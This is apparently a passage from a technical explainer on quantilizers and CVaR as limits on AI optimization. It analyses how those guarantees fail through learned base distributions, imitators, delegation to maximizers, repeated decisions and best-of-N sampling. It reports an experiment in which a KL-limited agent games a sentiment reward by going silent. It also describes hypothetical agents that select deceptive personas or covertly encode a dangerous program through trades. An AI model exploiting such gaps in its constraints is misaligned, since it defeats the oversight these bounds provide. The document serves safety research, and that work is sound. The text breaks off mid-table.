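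## What if the base distribution is wrong or leaves events out?

The 1/q cap limits how much an agent or an adversary can multiply a probability, so neither can make an event possible if its original probability is zero. CVaR therefore doesn't account for any disaster that its nominal model leaves out, and a quantilizer can't take a useful action that its base distribution never takes. A base distribution learned from data, by contrast, usually gives some probability to actions that the trusted source would never take, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability by up to 1/q.

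### Events with zero probability

Suppose the broker holding the portfolio from the first section could go bankrupt, which would cost the investor 1,000. If the nominal model omits bankruptcy, the CVaR never exceeds 100, the largest loss in the model, however small q is. Adding a 1% chance of bankruptcy would raise the CVaR at q = 0.01 from 100 to 1,000.

A quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution γ, no matter how small q is or how well the action scores. If the traders γ is based on would never set off a crash, the quantilizer won't either. It will also never make a profitable, harmless trade that none of them would think of.

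Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, compare three adversaries who can each tamper with a share ε of the nominal probability. The first deletes the outcomes with the lowest losses and rescales the rest, which gives CVaR. The second replaces a share ε of the distribution with anything at all, and the third can both delete and add. With ε = 0.01 and bankruptcy as the worst possible outcome, the results for the portfolio are these:

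| The adversary can | Worst average loss | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | CVaR at q = 1 − ε | 0.61 |
| Add | (1 − ε) × average loss + ε × largest possible loss | 10.5 |
| Delete and add | (1 − ε) × CVaR at q = 1 − ε, + ε × largest possible loss | 10.6 |

Only the last two formulas account for losses that the nominal model leaves out. They are also harder to use, because the worst average is infinite if losses have no upper limit. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues learn a region that contains nearly all outcomes and let the adversary add probability only inside it. They limit the contribution from outside it with an assumption about how heavy the tail is. In tests on inventory control, house prices and online comments, their method performed better on new data than standard robust methods.

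### How much error the bound tolerates

Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, so designers would have to learn it from records. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the learned and the trusted distributions give to any event (statisticians call this the total variation distance). An event with probability p under the trusted distribution then has probability at most p + δ under the learned one. This is the "delete and add" formula for a loss that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A quantilizer built on the learned distribution can multiply the result by 1/q, so

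probability of the event under the quantilizer ≤ (p + δ)/q.

For an event with a trusted probability of 1 in 100,000, the limits are as follows:

| Error δ | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 0.001 | 1.01% | 10.1% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 10.01% | no limit | no limit |

Once δ reaches q, the formula gives a limit of 100% or more, which rules out nothing. Well before that, the limit depends almost entirely on δ and hardly at all on how rare the event is among people.

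These limits are as tight as δ allows, because the whole error in a learned distribution can fall on one high-scoring action. Suppose the learned distribution for the stock-market agent moves one percentage point from bonds to the crash, raising the crash's probability from 1% to 2%. The 0.25-quantilizer then sets off a crash 8% of the time. Its average hidden cost rises from 9.2 to 17.1, and its average true utility falls from 8.0 to 3.7, below the 5.6 that people achieve. Average true utility also falls to 3.7 if the learned distribution instead omits plan B, the careful research, and gives its probability to bonds.

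Errors proportional to an action's probability are much less harmful. If the learned distribution never overstates that probability by more than a factor of 2, the limit becomes 2p/q, and actions that people never take keep a probability of zero. But a proportional guarantee is hard to get for rare actions because the records contain few or no examples of them.

Even a very accurate predictor can be a poor base distribution. Suppose it forecasts what one person will do in one situation, and assigns 99.9% probability to the action the person takes. A 0.001-quantilizer could then draw entirely from the remaining 0.1%, which may reflect the predictor's uncertainty more than anything the person would do. A distribution over many people's plans gives the quantilizer more real variety to select from.

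### Testing for rare disasters

Designers can also test the learned distribution by drawing actions from it and checking them for harm. If disasters have probability r, the chance that N independent draws contain none is (1 − r)^N. For N = 10,000, this chance is 5% when r is about 0.0003. So if all 10,000 draws are harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is about 0.03%, or roughly 3/N. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise a rate of 0.03% to 3%, and one with q = 0.001 could raise it to 30%. To lower the limit on the quantilizer's disaster rate to 1 in 1,000 at q = 0.01, designers would need 300,000 harmless draws.

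These figures already include the learning error, because the draws come from the distribution the quantilizer will use. Records of human behavior provide evidence only about the trusted distribution, so designers who rely on them have to add δ.

The 1/q bound gives no better limit here than testing the quantilizer directly. About 100 of the 10,000 draws fall in the top 1%, and these are draws from the 0.01-quantilizer. If all 100 are harmless, the limit on the quantilizer's disaster rate is about 3/100, the same 3%, and the designers have checked only 100 actions. But checking all 10,000 gives a result that holds for every proxy, so the designers can revise the proxy without repeating the test. Both tests rely on the testers to recognize harm, so a plan whose damage takes years to appear would pass either one.

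In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers estimate the probability that a model responds with some unwanted behavior to each query in a small test. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the highest such probability among the far larger number of queries in real use. If the forecast is p, a quantilizer that selects among the model's responses to the worst query would show the behavior with probability at most p/q. The method assumes that queries in real use resemble those in the test. The paper suggests building test sets from past usage and tracking the highest probability during deployment to see when the risk is growing.

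### Estimating the tail from data

CVaR estimates are also limited by scarce data, since at q = 0.01 only about 100 of 10,000 observations fall in the tail. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that the factor of 1/q in their error bound is unavoidable without stronger assumptions about the losses. The error shrinks more slowly when the tail is heavier. If losses raised to the power 1 + λ have a finite average, for some λ between 0 and 1, the error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−λ/(1+λ)) for n observations. With λ = 0.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data.

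They also bound the effect of a wrong model. If two distributions differ by δ and both meet the same tail condition, their CVaRs differ by at most

(C/q) × δ^(λ/(1+λ)),

where C depends on the tail condition. No bound can have a better dependence on δ under these assumptions. Because the CVaR of the hidden cost limits a quantilizer's average cost, this result also covers learned base distributions when harm has no upper limit. It is a weak guarantee, though. With λ = 0.5, making δ a thousand times smaller reduces the possible error only tenfold.

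The threshold where the tail begins can be even less stable than the CVaR. For the portfolio at q = 0.05, lowering the chance of losing 100 from 5.1% to 4.9% moves the threshold from 100 to 40, while the CVaR falls only from 100 to 98.8. Mulumudi and colleagues attribute part of the instability of CVaR decisions to such jumps, which can happen when few losses lie near the threshold.

To guard against a wrong model, an analyst might take the worst CVaR over a set of similar distributions. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) shows that standard sets can severely exaggerate the risk. One common set contains all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the nominal one. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If the nominal losses follow a power law, the worst CVaR grows roughly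 like the nominal CVaR raised to a fixed power greater than 1 as q shrinks. With a power of 1.5, a nominal CVaR of 10,000 would become about a million. The exaggeration is even worse for distributions with lighter tails.

Deo proposes a set of distributions built by extrapolating the tail from a less extreme level, where there is enough data, and excluding distributions with heavier tails. The worst CVaR in this set provably grows at the same rate as the true CVaR, provided the true tail has one of the regular shapes that extreme-value theory covers. The set can correct the estimated size of extreme losses, but like the ratio-bounded set, it contains no distribution that gives probability to an outcome the nominal model rules out.

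Faulty records are also a problem, because they tend to end up in the tail. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to predict reoffending from 5,049 records. When they minimized CVaR, accuracy fluctuated and was lower than with ordinary training. After they removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, CVaR training became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels brought the problem back but affected ordinary training only slightly.

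Zhai and colleagues recommend ignoring a small fraction of the highest losses before calculating CVaR. This helps if those losses come from faulty records, but it can also remove real disasters. Scoring errors can also affect a quantilizer trained on scored records. If 1% of the records have very high scores by mistake, a 0.01-quantilizer may copy only those records.

### Why imitators can't rule actions out

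Standard training penalizes an imitator heavily for leaving out things people do, but only lightly for including things they never do. Moving 1% of the probability to an action that people never take raises the usual training loss by only about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) per prediction. A 0.01-quantilizer could then take that action every time. Its density ratio would be 100 relative to the imitator's distribution, which the cap allows, but infinite relative to the human distribution.

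Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a similar result for agents with a KL penalty. An agent and a trusted person can both have a small KL divergence from an imitator, while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behavior and gives shorter explanations more weight. The argument goes like this:

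1. Take any explanation that fits the records, and an event that has never happened before.
2. Write a second explanation that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the agent's proxy almost perfectly.
3. The records can't distinguish the two, so the second explanation loses weight only for its extra length. If it is longer by Δ bits, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight.
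4. Once the event happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of about 2^−Δ to near-perfect pursuit of the proxy, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way.

If the extra instructions take 20 bits, that probability is about one in a million, and a quantilizer with 20 bits of selection could make the behavior nearly certain. More data doesn't remove the problem, because as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

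No real system learns in this ideal way, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. To keep the agent close to the original model, they limited the KL divergence over each conversation to 10 or 20 nats. The agent used much of this allowance early on to switch to empty messages, which often led to empty replies with a neutral, and therefore fairly good, score. Staying silent after that added little divergence. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 would also stay within 10 nats, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behavior that an imitator hasn't ruled out, but it doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behavior is usually simple,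 because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to being near-optimal.

### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend an imitator that keeps a set of plausible explanations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. With the right settings, the true explanation very likely stays in the set, and as long as it does, the imitator never overstates an action's probability.

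A quantilizer built on this imitator still takes each human action at most 1/q times as often as the people themselves do. Suppose one explanation gives a crash a probability of 0.02, research 0.08 and bonds 0.90, and another gives them 0, 0.10 and 0.90. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each, which is 0, 0.08 and 0.90, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.02. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses research 80% of the time and bonds 20% of the time, and never sets off a crash. If the second explanation is true, it chooses research 8 times as often as people do, which is within the cap of 10. When the lowest probabilities add up to less than q, the quantilizer has to ask for help some of the time.

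An imitator with this protection may omit useful actions as well as harmful ones, and the exact method is too demanding to compute. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on such a group without good reason to believe it covers all the important possibilities.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a practical rule for combining models. The algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k. After a fixed number of rejections, it abstains. An output is always rejected if at least s models give it zero probability, so a single model can block an output when s = 1.

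A quantilizer could use the accepted outputs as its base distribution. If a share z of draws passes the test, the probability of any event among accepted outputs is at most 1/z times its average probability under the safest s models. Quantilizing raises the factor to 1/(zq), which is 200 if half the draws pass and q = 0.01. This protects the quantilizer against a few bad models, but not against an error that all the models share, as they might if they learned from the same records.

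### Language models as base distributions

Jermyn suggests using a language model as the base distribution, with a prompt that asks how a good person would carry out the task. A single response should resemble the plan of a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Under stronger selection, according to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the model might write as a biologist more capable than anyone alive, whose inventions have harmful side effects, or as a deceptive AI system pretending to be that biologist. If deceptive characters write one response in 10,000 and those responses always score highest, a 0.001-quantilizer picks one of them 10% of the time.

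A commenter replied that quantilizing is meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, not to make generative models safer. On this view, the quantilizer should be compared with a maximizer, and the comparison favors the quantilizer if the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter was more worried that the training distribution itself might be unsafe, in which case p is already large and raising q can't reduce it.

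Another commenter proposed training the model on its own best outputs so that its typical output improves gradually. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden jump to a deceptive character, but thought a gradual path could plausibly also lead from an average human to a dangerous system. The cap on the density ratio relative to the original model also loosens with each round, reaching 1,000 after three exact rounds at q = 0.1.

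Carey points out that prompting is already a form of selection. A model of human text can act as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. If one document in a billion began with a given prompt, a harmful continuation could be up to a billion times as common after the prompt as in human writing as a whole. Keeping only the best 1% of responses would raise that limit to 100 billion. Knowing that most human writing is harmless is therefore of little use. Designers can instead treat the responses to a prompt as the base distribution, so that only the selection among responses counts, but then they need evidence that those responses are safe.

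Language models normally give every string of text some probability, so a quantilizer can find even a very unlikely useful answer if q is small enough. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones the original had failed to solve. On a hard graph-coloring task, one trained model got 96% of answers right at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original. On a leg-counting task, the trained model led by 28% to 4% at the first attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the original solved 40% of the questions and the trained model 30%. In these tests, training mostly made it easier to find answers that the original model could already produce, which is also what a quantilizer does. Training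 did reach new answers on a few tasks, which an exact quantilizer could not do if the original model gave those answers zero probability.

### Delegating to a maximizer

A quantilizer could undo its own restraint by building a maximizer or handing its task to an existing one. MIRI argues that it will avoid this if delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution γ, even if the maximizer would achieve a higher score. By the p/q rule, the quantilizer is unlikely to delegate as long as p, the probability of delegation under γ, is much smaller than q.

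Plans that delegate the task to an optimizer may be quite common. People already use automated systems to trade shares, plan routes and design parts, and an engineer who wants a good result may turn to an optimizer first. If a tenth of the recorded plans delegate to a program that maximizes the proxy, and those plans score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer delegates every time. With a learned base distribution, the limit on the probability of delegating is (p + δ)/q, where p is the true base probability of delegating and δ is the learning error. At q = 0.01, an error of 0.01 makes this limit uninformative by raising it to 1, even if people never delegate.

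The hidden cost of delegating to a maximizer has to include the effects of everything it does afterwards, because the cap doesn't apply to the maximizer's own actions. If delegation has a base probability of one in a million and leads to harm of 100 million units, it adds 100 to the average cost under γ and up to 10,000 to the average cost of a 0.01-quantilizer. The people whose actions γ describes might not delegate to a system that dangerous, or might supervise it more closely. The relevant base probability is therefore that of starting a powerful maximizer without effective supervision, which may be far lower than the probability of using any optimizer.

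## Does the guarantee survive many decisions in a row?

The 1/q bound covers a single draw from the base distribution. If an agent quantilizes afresh at every step, the density ratios multiply, so after T steps a sequence of actions can be q^(−T) times as likely as it is under γ. The bound stays at 1/q if the agent chooses its whole plan in one draw, or if the total hidden cost is the sum of the costs at each step and no choice affects the next one. An analyst can likewise calculate CVaR once for a whole run of events or again at every step.

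### How the ratios multiply

Suppose an agent makes T choices, and each time draws from the top fraction q of what a person would do in that situation. The probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of the actions and of the events that follow them. If the world responds to the agent as it would to a person, the event probabilities cancel when we divide the agent's probability for the history by the person's. What remains is a product of T density ratios, each of them at most 1/q, so

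probability of a history under the agent ≤ q^(−T) × its probability under γ.

A 0.5-quantilizer uses only 1 bit of selection per choice, but over 30 choices that adds up to 30 bits, so the limit on the density ratio rises to 2^30, or about a billion.

If no actions tie at the threshold, every sequence the agent can produce reaches this limit, with a density ratio of exactly q^(−T). A 0.5-quantilizer always picks from the better half of the options, and someone drawing at random from γ would do that 30 times in a row about once in a billion attempts. No single choice would look unusual, but the pattern can cause harm. For example, a buyer might press suppliers slightly harder than usual every day until they go bankrupt, and records of human behavior may contain no example of that pattern.

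### Taylor's two games

Taylor's first forum post uses two independent games to illustrate the problem. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its utility. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 12.5%.

An agent that quantilizes each game separately draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. An agent that quantilizes the pair ranks pairs by their sum and draws from the best eighth, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

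| Method | Pairs it can choose | Average total utility | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | Any | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilize the pair | Sum of at least 1.5 | 1.67 | 8 |
| Quantilize each game | Both at least 0.875 | 1.875 | 64 |

Now suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. The agent that chooses separately produces one every time, so its expected cost is 64 times the base cost. The agent that chooses jointly produces one time in eight, so its expected cost is 8 times the base cost. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

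An agent could choose separately and still keep the joint limit of 8 by using a larger q, about 0.35, in each game. Its average total would be 1.65, slightly less than the 1.67 from choosing jointly. The joint method does better because it can accept a 0.6 in one game if the other number is at least 0.9. Splitting the limit evenly across many choices allows very little selection in each. To keep a total limit of 100 over 100 choices, the agent would need a q of about 0.955 each time, discarding only the worst 4.5% of actions.

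Choosing everything in one draw is difficult because the agent has to rank complete plans before it acts, including its responses to whatever might happen along the way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a quantilizing agent that picks one policy at random and then follows it, for environments where some states give a false reward. The agent favors policies whose reward comes from many states, because a policy that visits only one state may be getting a false reward there. In one of the paper's examples, agents that add randomness to their individual actions spend nearly all their time in the wrong state, however much randomness they use.

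### When hidden costs add up

If the total hidden cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each game, the bound is 1/q again. Each cost depends on a single choice, whose density ratio is at most 1/q, so each expected cost, and therefore their sum, grows by at most that factor. Suppose an agent with q = 0.1 answers 1,000 unrelated emails, and a person's answers do 0.01 units of harm each on average. The person's expected total is 10 and the agent's is at most 100. This bound holds even if the agent's full set of answers is extremely unlikely under γ, because each cost depends on only one answer.

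Taylor warns against relying on this assumption and gives an example. An AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the two are equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI system could choose its trades so that the file contains the source code of a dangerous AI system.

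Each of these trades has a base probability of 50%, so each density ratio is 2. If costs were additive, the agent's cost would be at most twice that of random trading. But the probability that a million random trades would match the agent's file is 2^(−1,000,000).

Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't lead to this outcome. But an agent that coordinates its trades also satisfies the additive bound. Taylor suspects that independent quantilization is usually safe, and asks whether some weaker assumption about costs could allow it while still ruling out the coordinated trader.

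The multiplication rule gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of choices if the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m choices in independent games. Any m of the agent's choices have a combined density ratio of at most q^(−m), so the total cost grows by at most that factor. For example, if harm can come only from pairs of choices, a 0.1-quantilizer's limit is 100 times the base cost, whether it makes ten choices or ten thousand. This doesn't rule out the coordinated trader, whose cost depends on all million trades at once, but it does give designers a specific quantity to estimate, m.

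The guarantee can also fail with additive costs if one choice changes the situation in which the agent makes the next. Suppose a human trader borrows money on 1% of days when free of debt and repays it on half of days when in debt. In the long run, this trader is in debt one day in 51. Now a 0.5-quantilizer makes the same decisions, with a proxy that favors being in debt. It borrows on 2% of debt-free days. Once in debt it never repays, because keeping the debt makes up half of the human's choices, and the proxy ranks that half highest. It eventually stays in debt every day, although none of its decisions had a density ratio above 2. If each day in debt does one unit of harm, the costs add up from day to day, but the quantilizer's long-run average daily cost is still 51 times the human trader's.

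### Kosoy's version for Markov decision processes

Vanessa Kosoy's version of quantilization handles such cases by limiting how often the agent is in each state, instead of how often it takes each action. It uses a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. The MDP has a finite number of states, each with a reward. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

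A reference policy, such as a person's habits, takes the place of the base distribution. Let g(s) be the share of time that the reference policy spends in state s, and f(s) the share that the agent's policy spends there. (If the agent discounts the future, earlier steps count for more in these shares.)

As in Taylor's game against the proxy's errors, an adversary picks the hidden harm after seeing the agent's policy. The true reward in state s is R(s) − η × P(s), where R is the known reward and P is an unknown penalty. The penalty is never negative and averages at most 1 under the reference policy, while η sets its size. The adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest f(s)/g(s), so

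guaranteed reward = average of R under the agent's policy − η × (largest value of f(s)/g(s)).

Kosoy calls a policy that maximizes this guarantee "quantilal". In the debt example, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for each day in debt and 0 otherwise. The reference policy is in debt one day in 51, so a penalty that averages η could be as high as 51η for each day in debt. A quantilal agent that weights all future days equally therefore stays in debt only if 51η is less than 1. If 51η is more than 1, the agent borrows and repays about as often as people do.

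Because the penalty depends only on the current state, the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there. If each future step's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous step's, some quantilal policy is stationary, meaning that it uses the same action probabilities every time the agent is in a given state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize. Kosoy gives a linear programming algorithm that finds an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time. Quantilizers in general seem to have no efficient algorithm.

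An agent has to pass through some states to reach others, so it can't divide its time among states arbitrarily. The policy is therefore no longer a simple draw from a top fraction.

The assumption also rules out every penalty that depends on the order or combination of states. If the state in the share-trading example records only the latest trade, no penalty function can single out the million trades that encode a program. If designers included the full record of trades in the state, the ratio f(s)/g(s) would compare whole histories. But there are 2^1,000,000 possible records, too many for an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states. Kosoy's algorithm also requires the transition probabilities in advance, and Kosoy left unknown environments for later work.

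### CVaR over a whole run

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves a matching result for CVaR. An adversary can multiply the probability of each transition in an MDP by some factor, as long as the product of the factors along any run is at most 1/α. Here α is the size of CVaR's tail, as distinct from the quantilizer's q. The worst average cost this adversary can cause is the CVaR, at level α, of the run's total cost.

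An analyst could instead calculate CVaR afresh at each step. This is equivalent to letting an adversary multiply the probability of each step's outcome by up to 1/α, which can make a run of T steps up to α^(−T) times as likely. Chow and colleagues call this kind of measure very conservative, since the worst can happen at every step.

Suppose a business has a 10% chance of losing 10 each day, independently of other days, and α is 0.1.

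| Days | Average total loss | CVaR of the total | CVaR recalculated each day | Ratio the daily version allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 28.5 | 100 | 10 billion |

In the daily version, the adversary makes the loss certain every day. With one budget of 10 for both days, it can make the first day's loss certain, but this uses up the budget. The second day keeps its ordinary 10% chance of a loss, so the average total loss is 10 + 1 = 11.

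*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a training method in which a learned adversary disturbs the agent's environment. After each step, the adversary's budget is divided by the factor by which it multiplied the probability of the event that occurred. The budget therefore shrinks if the adversary made that event more likely and grows if it made the event less likely. In the paper's experiments, ACREL matched a leading existing method at finding policies with a good CVaR.

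The same accounting describes a quantilizer that chooses a whole plan but carries it out step by step. In Taylor's two games, the agent that quantilizes the pair has a total budget of 8, and dividing this by the density ratio of its first choice gives the budget for the second. If the first number is 1, the ratio is 4, so the remaining budget is 2 and the agent draws the second number from the top half. If the first number is 0.6, the ratio is 0.8, so the budget rises to 10 and the agent draws the second number from the top tenth. A lower ratio for the first choice therefore allows a more selective second choice.

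### What went wrong with dynamic programming

Dynamic programming solves ordinary sequential problems by working backwards from the best last action to the best first action. Finding the policy with the best CVaR is harder because the best last action also depends on how much of the adversary's budget is left. Chow and colleagues therefore added the remaining risk level to the state. This level starts at α, and each step multiplies it by the adversary's factor for the event that occurs. Their algorithm looks for the best action in every state at every risk level, and they claimed that it finds the optimal policy.

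Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble with a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50. Because these are rewards and α is 0.5, CVaR is the average of the lowest half of outcomes.

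- If the agent takes the certain 0, the lowest half consists entirely of zeros, and the CVaR is 0.
- If it gambles, the lowest half consists of a 20% chance of losing 50 and 30 percentage points of the chance of winning 10. The CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic program's answer is 4. Dividing the risk levels more finely doesn't help.

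The error arises because the dynamic program reverses the order of the moves. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds to it. The adversary would move all the probability to state 1 against the certain payment, but against the gamble it would lower the probability of state 1 to 0.4 and make the loss certain there. In the dynamic program, the adversary divides the probability between the two states before the agent picks its action. The adversary can then do no better than to give state 1 a probability of 0.6, which gives both actions a worst-case average of 4.

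Several later algorithms relied on the same step, and Hau and colleagues note that researchers had already used the method to plan the motion of automated vehicles. The mistake affects only the search for a policy. They confirm that the step-by-step calculation gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy. The mistake also doesn't affect methods that track the reward accumulated so far instead of the risk level.

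Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to policies whose actions depend on the risk level. In a similar example, the dynamic program finds a policy that takes a risky action if the level is above 0.5 and a safe one otherwise. It calculates that the adversary changes nothing, so the level stays at 0.5 and the agent acts safely. But the true worst case for an agent that acts safely doubles the probability of reaching that state, which would raise the level to 1, where the policy takes the risky action. No sequence of single steps can reproduce the true worst case while agreeing with the policy, so the dynamic program overstates the CVaR of the agent's behavior.

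Godbout and Durand prove that there isn't always a single policy that is optimal for every starting level of risk, although the method had seemed to offer one. In their example, agents that start at levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 can all reach the same state with the same remaining level, 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

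Kosoy's game avoids this problem because its adversary changes the rewards instead of the probabilities. The proof uses a minimax theorem, which guarantees that the game has the same value whichever side moves first, provided the agent can randomize.

### Shifts in actions and outcomes together

A CVaR-style cap on outcomes can relax the single-choice bound's assumption that actions have the same effects whoever takes them. Suppose a quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, and the real probability of each outcome, given the action, is at most 1/α times the nominal one. Writing N(x | a) for the nominal probability of outcome x after action a, we multiply the two limits:

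probability of taking a and getting x ≤ (γ(a)/q) × (N(x | a)/α) = γ(a) × N(x | a)/(qα).

The combined cap is 1/(qα), so the agent's average loss is at most the CVaR, at level qα, of the loss people would have under the nominal model. If no loss is negative, the agent's average loss is also at most 1/(qα) times the average of that loss.

For example, suppose people use a certain machine 1% of the time, and the nominal chance that it explodes when used is 0.1%, so the overall probability of an explosion is 1 in 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer might use the machine 10% of the time. If the real chance of an explosion is 1%, which is within the cap for α = 0.1, the overall probability rises to 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times higher. If both caps apply anew at each of T steps, the probability of an outcome over the whole run can rise by a factor of at most (qα)^(−T).

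Ni and Lai (2024) multiply ratios in the same way in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They want a policy whose CVaR stays low even if the model of the environment is wrong by a factor of up to K. CVaR contributes another factor of 1/α, for a total of K/α, so they conclude that the designer can ignore the model error and minimize ordinary CVaR at level α/K.

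This is correct for a single step, or if K limits the error over a whole run. But Ni and Lai apply K to each transition separately, and errors at successive transitions multiply. With K = 2 and α = 0.1, their rule allows for a total factor of 20, but over ten transitions model error alone could reach 2^10 = 1,024, and CVaR would raise that to 10,240.

They also consider models that are less reliable in some states than in others, and let K vary with the state and action. Their algorithm for this case extends the one from Chow and colleagues and is identical to it when K is 1 everywhere, so the counterexample from Hau and colleagues also applies to it.

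Another way to combine two sources of error is to put a single limit on both, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) does. The adversary can change the weight the agent's beliefs give to each model of the environment and the transition probabilities within each model. The factors by which it changes these probabilities multiply along each history. If their product never exceeds 1/α, the worst average return is the CVaR at level α, with no extra factor for the second source of error.

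## Do best-of-N sampling and KL penalties give the same protection?

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N actions from γ and keeps the one with the highest proxy utility, caps the density ratio at N, so it has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. A limit on KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio, so an agent can have a very small KL divergence from γ and still make a rare disaster thousands of times more likely. In practice, the harm from selection depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, and experiments have found both gains and losses as N grows.

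### Why best-of-N caps the ratio at N

Developers often use best-of-N with language models. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and a second model trained to predict quality, called a reward model, picks one.

Best-of-N can return an action a only if at least one of the N draws is a. Each draw is a with probability γ(a), so

probability of a under best-of-N ≤ N × γ(a).

The average hidden cost is then at most N times the average under γ, by the earlier proof. This bound holds however the agent picks among the N draws, even if some draws tie, the reward model is faulty, or the agent picks at random among the better draws.

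*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-N's output. If no two actions tie, best-of-N returns action a with probability F(a)^N − F⁻(a)^N, where F(a) and F⁻(a) are the base probabilities of scoring no higher than a and strictly lower than a. When scores vary continuously, an action that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution has a density ratio of N × u^(N−1). This ratio reaches N only at the highest score, whereas a quantilizer gives every action above its threshold its maximum density ratio.

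Best-of-N therefore gets less proxy utility from the same cap. If actions are ranked from 0 to 1, the average rank is N/(N + 1) under best-of-N and 1 − 1/(2N) under a quantilizer with q = 1/N. For N = 10, these are 0.909 and 0.95. About 35% of the time, none of the ten draws lands in the top tenth, so best-of-10 returns an action ranked below it.

Best-of-N is in effect a quantilizer with a random threshold. Given the second-highest score among the draws, the winner is a random draw from the part of γ that scores higher. That part averages 2/(N + 1) of γ's probability, or 0.18 for N = 10. A quantilizer with a fixed q of 0.18 has the same average rank as best-of-10, but its largest density ratio is only 5.5.

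In the stock-market example, best-of-4 with random tie-breaking causes a crash 3.9% of the time. Its average proxy utility is 15.8 and its average hidden cost is 8.9, so its average true utility is 6.9. The 0.25-quantilizer, which has the same cap, averages 8.0. A 0.25-quantilizer built by rejection sampling also needs four draws on average, but best-of-4 is more convenient because its designers don't have to know the threshold score in advance.

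### What a KL limit leaves open

KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio. A cap of 1/q therefore limits KL divergence to ln(1/q), and a quantilizer reaches this limit if no actions tie at its threshold. For best-of-N, Beirami and colleagues prove an upper limit of ln N − (N − 1)/N. The actual divergence can be far lower. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, it never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the result to continuous outputs and gives the matching limit for chi-squared divergence, (N − 1)²/(2N − 1).

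With continuous scores, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average rank | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 10 | 2.30 | 9.0 |
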